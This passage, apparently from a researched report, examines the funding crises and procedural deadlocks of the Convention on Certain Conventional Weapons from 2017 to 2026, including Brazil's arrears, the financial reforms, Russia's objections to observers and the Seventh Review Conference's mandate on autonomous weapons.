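The unit also credited the 5 per cent reserve that the 2021 review conference had added to the estimates. In the invented example, this reserve would raise the budget from 100,000 to 105,000 dollars. If states again paid 96 per cent, the UN would receive 100,800 dollars and could hold the session. A reserve of this size can cover many small debts, but not a missed payment by the United States, China, Japan or Germany, each of which owes more than 5 per cent of the total on the current scale.

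### If a state does not pay

Under the 2017 measures, a party that does not pay keeps all its rights. It can attend meetings, speak, propose new rules and block a consensus, including one on the budget. The measures do not provide for interest on late payments or for suspension.

When a party's debts equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years and it cannot pay, the parties encourage it to seek help from the UN's financial service in Geneva and to inform the chair. This is milder than the rule in the UN Charter, under which a member that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention can also take away a debtor's voting rights, as The Trench notes.

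The main pressure on debtors is publicity. The UN publishes monthly reports on who has paid, and the annual meeting has an agenda item on finances. The support unit also contacts debtors directly. In its 2025 report, it urged governments to pay at the start of the year but mentioned no penalty.

Publicity probably works best on governments that have overlooked an invoice or been slow to process it. Kolarov listed a complicated billing process and the slow settlement of invoices among the causes of the landmine treaty's difficulties. Fifty-one parties to the Biological Weapons Convention each owed less than 100 dollars in early 2017. Letters may clear up many such small debts without bringing in much money, because Brazil alone accounted for 78.6 per cent of that treaty's shortfall. Since 2001 it had paid its dues in full only in 2011.

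When a meeting is cancelled because some states have not paid, the states that did pay lose it too. A government that values the meeting has a reason to pay, but one that is indifferent to it, or would prefer less discussion of its weapons, has little to lose by not paying. Late payers are not necessarily trying to obstruct the Convention, since budget problems at home can also delay payment.

Barring parties in debt from taking part in decisions would be a severe penalty in a forum that works by consensus, because they would lose their veto. It would also be hard to introduce, since parties already in debt could block it.

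## Why were meetings cancelled in 2017, and has the cause been repaired?

In 2017 three of the Convention's meetings were cancelled because its account did not hold enough money to pay for them. They were the first session of the new expert group on autonomous weapons and the experts' meetings under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V. Several governments owed money, and the largest debtor, Brazil, had not paid since 2010. Debts like these had not stopped the meetings before, but the UN now required the money in advance.

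### From the review conference to the cancellation

The financial trouble started in 2016. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017), a page of blog posts on disarmament, describes despair in Geneva a few weeks before that December's review conference, when nobody knew whether it could take place. The president-designate held two informal briefings about money in November. Kim Won-soo, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, wrote to every state with unpaid dues. Chasing payments had become a major part of the support unit's work.

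The conference did go ahead. Pakistan had presided over it, and ten months later its ambassador in Geneva, Farukh Amil, told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 17th meeting* (2017) that unpaid contributions had put the conference at serious risk of postponement. He said the organisers had saved it with "drastic cost-cutting measures".

So the parties knew that money was short when they created the expert group. They gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, split into two sessions. According to the United Nations report of the 2017 annual meeting, the first session would run from 24 to 28 April if the financial conditions were met by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. The second would follow in November. The review conference ended on 16 December 2016, so governments had less than eleven weeks to meet the March deadline.

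The conference also put the Convention's finances on the agenda of every annual meeting. It asked the chair-designate for 2017, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, to report on possible savings and on how to work with Umoja, the UN's new accounting system.

On 1 March, the day of the deadline, Rowland wrote to the parties asking them to pay their old debts and their 2017 contributions as soon as possible. The April session did not take place, which left the dates in August.

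Rowland issued further warnings, and on 30 May he cancelled the August session as well. The United Nations' *CCW* (2017), a session timetable, lists a two-hour meeting on the Convention's finances at the Palais des Nations that afternoon. The August session was then 83 days away. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had heard that spring that they would need to decide three months in advance whether their own meeting could take place, so Rowland probably could not have waited much longer.

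Davis and Verbruggen write in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a review of 2017 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the group's meetings planned for April and August did not take place. These were alternative dates for one session, so the group lost five days of talks, not ten. The experts' meetings under the two protocols took three days in total in the 2018 programme. If the meetings planned for 2017 were about as long, the parties lost around eight days in all.

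The other ten days of meetings went ahead in November as planned. The expert group met from 13 to 17 November, the two protocol conferences took a day each, and the annual meeting followed from 22 to 24 November.

What happened to the support unit's staff is less clear. BWPP's *The BWC Financial Situation and the Start of Private Meetings* (2017), a report from a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention that December, mentions in passing that the unit's contracts had not been renewed. But the official record of the November meeting lists two officials from the unit, Bantan Nugroho and Hine-Wai Loose, who had also served the review conference a year earlier. Their contracts may have lapsed for a time, or the UN may have found another way to pay them.

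### Who owed the money

The best figures from early 2017 combine the debts to four treaties that UNODA's Geneva branch serves: this Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. According to Arms Control Law, states owed the four a total of 929,112 dollars. Brazil owed 652,657 dollars, or 70 per cent of the total.

Brazil owed 298,459 dollars of this to the Biological Weapons Convention and about 354,000 dollars to the other three treaties combined. It therefore owed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons at most about 354,000 dollars, and may have owed much less.

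By the end of May, Brazil's share of the four treaties' debts had risen to 86 per cent, according to *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that want a ban on autonomous weapons. This does not necessarily mean that Brazil owed more. If it still owed the same amount, the other debtors had together reduced their debts from about 276,000 to 106,000 dollars. In that case, the letters and published lists would have worked quite well on the other debtors but not on Brazil, which owed the most.

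Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, raised the matter on Twitter with Benoni Belli, a policy planner at Brazil's foreign ministry. According to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*, he replied that "other payments will be made this year". There was reason to doubt this, because Brazilian officials had said in the summer of 2016 that money was on its way to the Biological Weapons Convention, but Brazil's debt to that treaty had not fallen by the following February.

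Brazil had been in recession for two years, which may explain some of the delay. But it had failed to pay even in years when its economy was growing well, and it also owed money to the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Neglect, or a finance ministry with other priorities, seems a better explanation for the unpaid contributions than a deliberate attempt to stop the talks on autonomous weapons. Brazil came out in favour of a ban on these weapons that same year, as Davis and Verbruggen note. Its debts also predated the expert group by several years and extended to treaties that have nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Russia had openly opposed creating the group, but it did not block the decision, and the Campaign did not name it as a debtor.

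### How much money was missing?

The three cancelled meetings were cheap. At later prices they would have cost roughly 184,000 dollars, a little over half of what Brazil owed to this Convention and the landmine and cluster munitions treaties together. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2023 Group of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2022) puts a two-day experts' meeting under Amended Protocol II at 33,400 dollars, most of it for interpretation. The 2026 estimates put an extra week of the autonomous weapons group at 117,300 dollars. The total assumes that the experts' meeting under Protocol V costs about as much as the one under Amended Protocol II.

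But the parties had gone on meeting for years after Brazil's last payment, and they held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. Davis and Verbruggen attribute the shortage of funds to both unpaid contributions and a UN financial system that required the whole cost of a meeting in advance. The breakdown came when it did because the UN enforced that rule more strictly, but the rule would have done much less damage if the parties had paid on time.

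Timing also mattered, because contributions arrive over the course of the year and the parties had scheduled a meeting for April. By November there was enough cash for ten days of meetings. Late payments must have helped, and the cancellations had presumably lowered the year's costs.

In 2017 the Convention lacked a reserve that could carry it through a few months of late payments. The consensus rule had little to do with the cancellations, since the parties had already agreed to hold the August session and a majority vote would not have supplied the missing money. A larger support unit could have sent more payment reminders, but it would also have needed more money for salaries, which were already at risk.

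### How campaigners and governments reacted

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was "deeply disappointed". It appealed to Brazil to pay and asked the parties to look for savings without cancelling important meetings. Wareham also argued that if the Convention could not act, governments should pursue other options, including national laws and a new treaty banning the weapons. Mines Action Canada, one of the Campaign's founding members, called on the Canadian government to take the lead. Its director, Paul Hannon, said Canada had often acted when the Convention was stuck. The best-known case is the 1997 treaty on landmines, which governments negotiated outside the Convention and signed in Ottawa.

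These groups had wanted a ban since before the cancellation, which gave them a new argument for one. But they were right that the forum was fragile, since governments that supported the talks and had paid what they owed still could not hold the session.

An open letter from 116 people in industry called for renewed efforts on autonomous weapons. It was dated 21 August, the day the cancelled session would have opened.

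Governments were more restrained in public. Amil told the General Assembly's committee in October that the cancellations were regrettable and that the Convention's finances were becoming "increasingly acute". Finland, speaking for the Nordic countries at the same meeting, did not mention the lost session and said it was very pleased that the expert group would begin work in November. When the group met, its chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, said he regretted that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion of the subject.

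The cancellations delayed the formal talks, which would have started twelve weeks earlier with an August session and nearly seven months earlier with one in April. The group spent most of its five days in November on panels about technology, military use, and law and ethics, and could not agree on a working definition of the weapons. With a second week in 2017, it might have finished the panels sooner and had more time for its recommendations. The main question was whether to move towards concrete legal or political steps. A small number of states, most notably the United States and Russia, thought it was too early to do so, and an extra week would probably not have changed their minds.

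### What the parties changed in 2017

On 6 July, five weeks after the cancellation, Rowland sent the parties a letter with proposals. He submitted a report to the annual meeting in November, where the head of the UN's financial service in Geneva also gave a presentation. Eighteen delegations, including Brazil's, took part in the discussion, and France spoke for itself and eleven other countries.

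The meeting agreed by consensus on eighteen financial measures, even though it had failed to agree on a revised agenda that Rowland had prepared after consultations on the use of weapons in populated areas. The parties could agree on financial measures while deadlocked on weapons, perhaps because very few governments benefit from badly run accounts.

Several measures dealt with the timing of payments. Previously, the UN could not send firm invoices until the parties had approved a budget, usually in November or December, and many governments received them too late to pay early in the new year. Under the new system, the parties adopt a final budget for the next year together with a preliminary one for the year after. In November 2017 they approved a budget for 2018 and a provisional figure for 2019, so the UN could prepare the 2019 invoices without waiting for the next annual meeting.

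If the final budget is higher than the preliminary one, the UN sends a second invoice for the difference. If it is lower, governments pay the original amount and get the surplus back later as a credit. Either way, most of the money can come in sooner. The measures also set the invoice date as the last day of the preceding year or 30 days after the parties adopt the budget, whichever is later.

Under the strict wording of 2016, one persistent debtor could block a meeting that everyone else had paid for. The 90-day rule of 2017 also does not mention debts from earlier years. This was arguably the most useful change, because the parties could meet again without first persuading Brazil to pay.

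Returning surpluses had drained cash from the account while debts remained unpaid, so the measures also slowed those returns. The UN has a year to close its books, and any credits then count towards the bills for the following year. A surplus from 2018, for example, would stay in the account throughout 2019 and reduce contributions for 2020. If a state has both credits and old debts, the UN applies the credits to the debts before the state can deduct anything from its next payment.

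The UN seems to have fallen behind this timetable, since credits from as far back as 2018 were still available to governments in 2023. The delay was unfair to the governments that had overpaid, but it left more cash in the account, which may have helped keep the meetings going.

Two measures were meant to prevent unexpected costs. Before the parties make a decision with significant financial implications, the chair must ask the secretariat for a report on the cost. If spending looks likely to exceed the budget, the chair must first consider savings, which the parties must approve. There were also small savings, such as printing only decision documents and draft final reports.

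The parties did not strictly follow the 90-day rule even in the report that contained it. They set the deadline for the expert group's April 2018 session at 1 February, only 67 days before the session opened. The group still met that April, and again in August.

None of these measures did much about non-payment itself, since debtors still faced no penalty.

### The Working Capital Fund and the five-year budget

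The threat to the staff needed a separate solution, because a meeting can move from April to August if money is late, but salaries are due every month. In November 2017 the parties asked the next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, to look for further measures in 2018 to make the support unit's work more stable.

In 2019 governments created the Working Capital Fund, which gives the CCW Implementation Support Unit cash during the year while their regular contributions are still arriving. Payments into the fund are voluntary. The unit reported that the fund held 407,504 dollars in September 2025. The unit's staff are estimated to cost about 620,900 dollars in 2026, so the fund could cover them for almost eight months. In early 2017 the unit had enough money to last until the end of April. A fund of this size could have kept it going until late December at today's costs.

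The fund supports the unit but does not pay for meetings, so it would not have saved the August session. It also works best when payments are late but eventually arrive. If a state never pays, other governments have to refill the fund with voluntary donations, and they may not want to cover another state's debt.

One of the two important additions that the 2021 review conference made to the financial rules was the five-year budget, which extended the idea behind the preliminary budgets of 2017. By mid-September 2025, two months before the parties approved the 2026 meetings, the support unit had worked with the UN's finance staff on issuing the 2026 invoices. This system gives a government that needs several months to process a bill a better chance of paying by January.

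The other addition, the 5 per cent reserve in the cost estimates, is modest. The landmine treaty had a 15 per cent reserve, which the Oslo Review Conference's *Proposed decisions on the predictability and sustainability of the UN assessed contributions* (2019) recommended keeping. A larger reserve makes cancellations less likely, but governments must pay more in advance and wait to get the surplus back.

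### Has it worked?

A complete series of yearly payment rates would best show whether the repairs have worked, but the public record has gaps. The support unit keeps the status of contributions and each party's invoices on password-protected pages. UNODA's *Financial Matters* refers governments to a restricted area and a Financial Dashboard, which shows payments by country and treaty. Outsiders could name Brazil as a debtor in 2017 because they had the UN's summary of who owed what. If less of this information is now public, campaigners will find it harder to press debtors to pay.

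The table covers the years with clear information about either money or its effect on meetings.

| Year | Money | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Debts of $929,112 to four treaties together early in the year | No first session of the autonomous weapons group and no experts' meetings under the two protocols |
| 2018 | 1 February deadline for an April session | Autonomous weapons group met in April and August |
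| 2019 | Creation of the Working Capital Fund | Autonomous weapons group met for seven days instead of ten |
| 2023 | Full funds for the annual meeting in October, about two months after the 90-day deadline | Annual meeting held in November |
| 2025 | 91.4% of the year's bills paid by 31 August; $117,469 still due, plus $169,049 from earlier years | All three kinds of meeting lost in 2017 took place; annual meeting cut from three days to one |

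Two entries in the right-hand column could look like signs of further money trouble. In 2019 the autonomous weapons group met for three days fewer than the year before, but a political disagreement over how much time the subject deserved is a more likely explanation than cost. Three days cost about 70,000 dollars at later prices, or 5 per cent of a normal year's bill, and even the United States would have saved less than 16,000. Governments may well have talked about cost, as the 2017 cancellations were recent.

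The 2025 annual meeting was shorter because its chair had accepted the job on that condition, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format* (2025) confirms.

The evidence from 2025 is encouraging on the whole. In September, the autonomous weapons group held its second session and the experts met under both protocols, although 8.6 per cent of the year's contributions were still unpaid. There were also old debts of 169,049 dollars, which could have prevented the meetings under the strict wording of 2016.

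Some governments still pay late. Bills are due at the start of the year, and eight months later parties still owed 117,469 dollars for 2025. Including older debts, they owed nearly 287,000 dollars, about a fifth of one year's bill.

The missing contributions were also larger than the reserve. Even if the 5 per cent applied to the whole budget, including salaries, the reserve would be about 65,000 dollars, little more than half of the year's missing contributions. A 15 per cent reserve would have covered them. The parties could still hold their meetings because a shortfall at the end of August does not necessarily leave a particular meeting unfunded, and because actual costs are often lower than the estimates.

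The margin had been thinner in 2023, when the money for the annual meeting arrived after the UN's deadline and the UN held the meeting anyway. That was one of the years when governments could deduct their credits from their bills, so less new cash may have come in than usual. The parties cannot count on the UN to relax its deadline every time, particularly while it is short of cash itself.

Today's arrangements might well have saved the session of August 2017 if Brazil's arrears had been the only problem. Brazil's rate on the UN scale was then about 3.8 per cent, so a 5 per cent reserve would have just covered a complete failure to pay that year, and its older debts would no longer have counted against the meeting. But almost every other state would have had to pay by late May. The five-year budget makes it easier to pay by then but does not oblige any state to do so.

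The parties do not treat the problem as solved. They decided in 2024 to continue monitoring the Convention's finances, according to the United Nations (2025), and the agenda of the preparatory committee for the 2026 review conference included a presentation by the secretariat on the financial situation. In his opening remarks, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the chair gave no sign of an emergency like the one ten years earlier. He expected three full days of work and had the autonomous weapons group's final report to discuss.

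A missed payment by one of the largest contributors would be a much harder test. Suppose the United States had paid nothing in 2025. It owed about 307,000 dollars, roughly 140,000 for the support unit and 167,000 for meetings. The Working Capital Fund could have covered the unit's shortfall for that year and most of the next two. But the meeting budgets include a reserve of only about 35,000 dollars, which would have left some 132,000 uncovered. That is more than the cost of a week of talks on autonomous weapons, so the parties could have lost as much meeting time as the expert group did in 2017.

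## Why did annual meetings shrink again after the money came in?

The parties had planned three days for the Convention's annual meeting of November 2025, but according to Varella it lasted 31 minutes. They had paid more than nine-tenths of that year's bills by the end of August, and the autonomous weapons group had held both of its sessions, so a shortage of money probably wasn't the cause. The meeting shrank after two years of deadlock over how far outside organisations may take part.

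A shortage of money can still shorten disarmament meetings. The parties to the treaty on cluster munitions lost a day of their meeting in September 2024, and a footnote in the United Nations report gives "financial constraints" as the reason. The Convention's own reports for 2023 and 2025 have no such footnote, although both include a reminder to the parties to pay.

### How one objection makes a meeting informal

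At the start of an annual meeting, the parties confirm the rules of procedure that an earlier review conference adopted. These rules cover matters such as who may speak and how the meeting takes decisions. Chapter 10 deals with observers, including UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups.

Confirming the rules requires consensus. If one party objects, the meeting has no agreed rules, so it has no agreed way to overrule the objection. The chair can look for a compromise or propose informal mode, in which delegates keep speaking but the session has no formal standing. In 2024 the chair proposed dropping the UN webcast and keeping all the other usual conference services.

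The parties go back to formal mode to adopt the final report. They can do this without confirmed rules as long as nobody objects. They can therefore fail to agree on how to hold a debate and still approve the next year's dates and costs.

### From late evenings to whole meetings

In 2022 delegates used informal mode mainly to finish a report. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* covers that July's session of the autonomous weapons group, where delegates discussed the draft report without a webcast or a recording. When formal time ran out, Russia asked for campaigners and the Red Cross to leave. Many states objected, but the chair sent the observers out.

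The annual meeting that November still had an ordinary general debate, but its formal time ended at six o'clock on the last day with no agreement on how long the expert group should meet in 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022) reports that delegates then moved to another room, without interpreters, where Russia again asked for civil society to leave. The chair, Poland's ambassador Zbigniew Czech, gave way. Some states wanted 20 days of expert meetings, but after several hours the parties settled on the ten that Russia wanted.

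More money might have paid for interpreters that evening, which would have helped delegates who work in other languages. It probably would not have changed Russia's position on the number of days.

In 2023 the dispute moved to the start of the meeting. On 15 November Russia refused to confirm the rules unless observers spoke only in informal mode. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists 22 states that defended the existing practice, among them the United States, Mexico and Japan. The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, made several proposals over a full day, but Russia accepted none. The parties then held the whole meeting informally, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls unprecedented.

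On the last day, observers had to leave while the parties negotiated the final report. Some of the talks ran so late that the UN's energy-saving system reportedly turned off the lights. According to the United Nations report, the parties still agreed on a new mandate for the autonomous weapons group, scheduled the meetings for 2024 and approved the estimated costs.

The 2024 meeting, under the Bulgarian ambassador Yuri Sterk, went much the same way. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, writes that the dispute over the rules took up almost the entire first day and that delegations then rushed through their statements on the second. Based on the meeting's average estimated cost per day, the parties spent about 65,000 dollars on the first day without settling anything. France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States regretted that the conferences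 under the two protocols, earlier the same week, had been unable to discuss matters of substance.

The parties spent the third day on the final report, mainly on how to describe the switch to informal mode. Russia wanted the text to state that the parties had decided on it. Most speakers wanted to call it a practical arrangement that the chair had proposed because there was no consensus. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), has more than a hundred entries for this part of the meeting, about a quarter of them Russian. The parties finally wrote that the chair had proposed informal mode, that nobody had objected, and that this set no precedent.

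### Russia's grounds and the replies

K. V. Vorontsov, the head of Russia's delegation, argued at the Protocol V conference on 10 November 2025 that chapter 10 is too vague and does not give outside organisations an automatic right to speak at official plenary meetings (*Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, 2025). He said these organisations should contribute expertise and avoid politicising the discussion.

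Russia was willing to confirm the rules on these conditions:

- Observers may attend the official plenary meetings and submit working papers.
- Each may speak once, informally, in a part of the meeting set aside for this purpose.
- That part comes only after the parties have discussed every substantive item on the agenda.
- The statements must be strictly non-political.

Vorontsov added that this would save time. If the other parties disregarded the conditions, the decision to confirm the rules would lapse and they would have to make it again. The conditions also covered regional intergovernmental organisations, so they would presumably have applied to the European Union, which had condemned Russia's war against Ukraine at these meetings.

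Austria replied in 2024 that delegations can already deal with a political statement by raising a point of order, which is an immediate request for the chair to apply the rules. It thought the text made it clear enough that observers were meant to take an active part. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily, since this came close to amending them, and Peru agreed. Niger, a country affected by the weapons in question, said it had hoped to discuss substantive issues.

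Russia may have a point about the wording, because defenders of the current arrangement rely partly on custom. In a joint *Working paper* (2025), Australia and 49 other states ask for observers to take part in line with the rules and "longstanding established practice". That practice would matter less if chapter 10 fully settled who speaks and when.

The argument about saving time is weaker. Observers, including the European Union, made nine statements at the 2024 meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. These probably took less time than the dispute about whether to allow them. Even with limits on observers, Russia would still have faced much of the criticism it considered political, because governments made it too. In 2024 Ukraine delivered a statement for 46 states expressing concern that Russia was failing to comply with the Convention.

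Russia did not get everything it wanted from the informal debate either. Its conditions would have let Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch speak only once each, after the governments had finished. According to the list of speakers, Stop Killer Robots spoke between Japan and Germany, and Human Rights Watch spoke three times. But the observers spoke informally, as Russia had demanded, and the public could not follow them on the UN's webcast.

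Support for observers was broad, but the number of states formally backing them fell slightly. Australia submitted a joint paper on the value of observers each year, on behalf of 56 states in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) includes the United States among the signatories, but it did not sign in 2025. Its absence does not show that it had come to share Russia's view.

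Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, concludes from these disputes that the Convention is becoming a "one-state forum", in which a single delegation uses consensus as a veto, and that governments should either abolish the veto or negotiate elsewhere. Russia (2024) argues instead that the Convention is the best forum for these subjects because consensus balances humanitarian concerns against national security. It also thanks the support unit and welcomes the financial rules of 2021. Russia was in dispute with the other parties, but there is no sign that it wanted to deprive the Convention of money or staff.

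### Why the expert group kept working

The autonomous weapons group has the same members, support staff and consensus practice as the annual meeting, yet it continued to hold formal sessions. It confirmed its rules on the opening day of its March 2023 session, according to CCW (2023), a draft of the group's report. The annual meeting failed to do so eight months later.

One possible legal reason is that the decision giving the group its mandate also specifies which rules apply to it, so a party that refused to confirm them would be going back on something it had already accepted.

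Russia also had a political reason to keep the expert group going. Many governments wanted to take up autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt resolutions. The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that separate consultations in New York could undermine the expert group, which it called inclusive and open to relevant international entities. This defence of the group is in tension with Russia's position in the annual meetings. But a stalled expert group would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to New York, whereas Russia lost little when an annual meeting stalled, as long as the parties still approved the next year's programme.

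### A chair on condition

Three regional groups failed to find a chair for the meeting. On 17 October 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Kafeero of Uganda, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. According to the United Nations report, the meeting would take only the administrative and procedural decisions needed to continue work in 2026, though governments could submit their views in writing. The parties accepted these terms on condition that the terms did not bind future meetings.

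Only Kafeero and the American delegate appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025). The written papers were a poor substitute for debate. Most appeared only in English, and those from Cuba and Venezuela only in Spanish. Australia's two papers are dated 26 November, two weeks after the meeting, so nobody there could have answered them. In *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted alone, Australia regretted the shortened meeting and called for an end to "obstructionist tactics".

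The official report does not explain why the three groups had no candidate. Varella finds their difficulty unsurprising after meetings in which some states refused to confirm the rules and blocked observers. This is plausible, because a chair could expect to spend days on procedure and achieve little.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. The Non-Aligned Movement gave up its right to the chair for 2023 before Russia first blocked the rules that November, and the Western group nominated Villegas instead. But the disputes of 2022 had already shown what the job could involve. The reluctance also lasted beyond the 2025 meeting, where the Eastern European group gave up its turn to preside over the 2026 review conference. The parties passed the task to the Non-Aligned Movement, with no candidate yet named.

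The short format also avoided another dispute over the rules. Vorontsov had repeated Russia's conditions two days earlier, but without a general debate the meeting did not have to decide when observers could speak. The final report does not record any confirmation of the meeting's own rules.

### The same objection under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention had the same trouble. Its annual meetings have been brief and procedural since its 2022 review conference, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), a report by Richard Guthrie, who follows the treaty's meetings. Russia objected to the terms on which observers would take part, and without agreed rules the parties could not hold a substantive meeting. They took only the decisions needed for the following year's work. By December 2025 they had not properly discussed the budget, efforts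 to attract new members or the support unit's annual report since 2022.

That treaty did have a chair for its 2025 meeting, the Australian ambassador Clare Walsh, but Guthrie could not predict whether the meeting would deal with anything of substance. So a willing chair does not remove the obstacle if a party keeps withholding its agreement to the rules.

A working group on strengthening the treaty kept meeting, as the autonomous weapons group did in Geneva. But the working group ended its seventh session in December 2025 without adopting its final report, and its chair scheduled an eighth for February 2026. Delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft when the session closed. Guthrie complains that Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation supported. An intern from the support unit edited the text on screen as delegates spoke, and Guthrie thinks the week would have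 gone more slowly without this help.

The Biological Weapons Convention also relies on a small support unit, so comparing it with the CCW cannot show how a treaty with a large secretariat would have fared under the same objection.

### What a secretariat could have done

A standing secretariat with its own head could have kept some work going. The head might have opened the 2025 meeting and presided until the parties elected a chair, if the treaty or the rules allowed it. Staff could have held technical seminars, published analyses of national reports and briefed delegations without waiting for a general debate. The existing officials already do a little of this. During the 2024 informal session, they gave presentations on finances, the support unit, sponsorship and compliance.

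These activities can inform governments but cannot replace an exchange between them or a decision by them. The table separates the two for the main problems of 2022 to 2025.

| Problem | What more staff could have done | What the parties had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate for chair | Sound out ambassadors earlier, offer more help with the work | Who takes the chair, and on what terms |
| Rules not confirmed | Draft compromises, explain past practice | Whether to use the rules |
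| Dispute over observers | Arrange seminars and side events for them | When observers may speak in the meeting |
| Length of expert sessions | Estimate costs, prepare papers so that the time goes further | Ten days or twenty |

A determined head of secretariat might have gone further and organised substantive work over Russia's objection. This would probably have started a new dispute about money, because Russia insists that the Convention may spend only what the parties have approved. The secretariat would also have risked its reputation for impartiality, which it needs when it advises chairs.

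A majority vote would probably have ended the deadlock over the rules on the first morning, since at least 22 states spoke for the existing practice in 2023. The stakes were also fairly low, because losing a vote on when campaigners may speak does not require a state to give up any weapon. But the parties would first have to agree by consensus to allow such votes.

Voting helps less when states disagree about substance. The Ad Hoc Group was negotiating a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States announced in 2001 that it could not accept the result. Guthrie believes the group could have continued if it had not needed consensus. It might then have finished the protocol, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the United States could have stayed out.

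A vote could not have forced an unwilling ambassador to take the chair in 2025 either. But more ambassadors might have volunteered if they had known that the meeting could quickly settle procedural disputes by vote.

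## What do the review conferences do, and what happened in November 2026?

At a review conference, the parties look back at how the Convention is working and decide what to do next. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years on an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Disputes over procedure prevented them from reviewing how the Convention is working at all.

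### A five-year habit

The parties hold a review conference every five years by choice, and earlier meetings make the arrangements for each one. The dates, cost estimates and draft agenda for the 2026 conference came from the annual meeting of November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes. A single objection at that meeting could have left the conference without a date.

| Review conference | An institutional result |
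|---|---|
| First, 1995–96 | Amended Protocol II, with its yearly conference and national reports |
| Second, 2001 | Expert group on explosive remnants of war, which prepared Protocol V |
| Third, 2006 | Compliance reports on the whole Convention |
| Fourth, 2011 | End of the expert group's talks on cluster munitions, after the parties failed to agree on a protocol |
| Fifth, 2016 | Expert group on autonomous weapons |
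| Sixth, 2021 | Five-year budget |
| Seventh, 2026 | Two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons |

The first conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and banned blinding lasers there, but governments could not agree on mines. They needed two more sessions in Geneva, the last ending in May 1996.

Recent conferences have had less time. According to the UN's *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2008), the third ran from 7 to 17 November 2006, which gave delegates nine working days, compared with five in 2026. Preparation also started earlier in 2006. The experts had a draft final document ready by 13 October, more than three weeks before the opening, according to the UN's *Procedural report* (2006). In 2026 the drafts of the final declaration and report went out on 13 November, the Friday before the conference, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet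 bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

### What depends on the cycle

The parties have come to leave large decisions to these conferences. The autonomous weapons group had to report to the 2026 conference, and the budget approved in 2021 covered the years up to it. Governments that want a new protocol also aim for a review conference. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the November conference a critical opportunity because review conferences take place only every five years.

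The importance of review conferences is more political than legal. The parties can take the same decisions at an annual meeting, and often have. They adopted Protocol V that way in 2003, overhauled the Convention's finances in 2017, and gave the autonomous weapons group a new mandate in 2023. No review conference since 1996 has adopted a new protocol.

Still, the campaigners had reason to treat November 2026 as special. The annual meetings had spent much of their time on procedure since 2023, and the 2025 meeting made only administrative decisions. A government hoping to start treaty negotiations had few other openings under the Convention.

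### What a missed conference costs

Supporters of a treaty had lost a similar chance in December 2021, when Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). The parties let the expert group continue without a concrete goal, as Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported. Germany's disarmament ambassador, Thomas Goebel, nevertheless said he understood the decision as a mandate to agree on concrete measures the following year.

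It took almost five years for the group to get a clearer task, which came in November 2023 with the mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes the mandate as a "carefully crafted formula". The word "elements" meant that the group would prepare the parts of an agreement, but not necessarily a complete treaty text. The mandate also left open what kind of instrument this would be, so some governments could work towards a binding protocol while others had a political declaration in mind.

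Under its mandate, the expert group was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it didn't. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft of 18 December 2025, was still provisional, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the group reached consensus on the whole text.

The new two-year mandate extends the work to 2028, seven years after the missed opportunity of 2021. If the parties adopt a binding protocol in 2028, it will enter into force only after enough states accept it. Protocol V took three years from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would apply from about the end of 2031.

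The five-year cycle explains only part of this delay. The countries that refused negotiations in 2021 could have refused again at any annual meeting, and more frequent review conferences would have given them more chances to refuse. The cycle did lengthen the delay after 2023, because the group had three years until its deadline and used all of them.

### The expert group's report of 4 September

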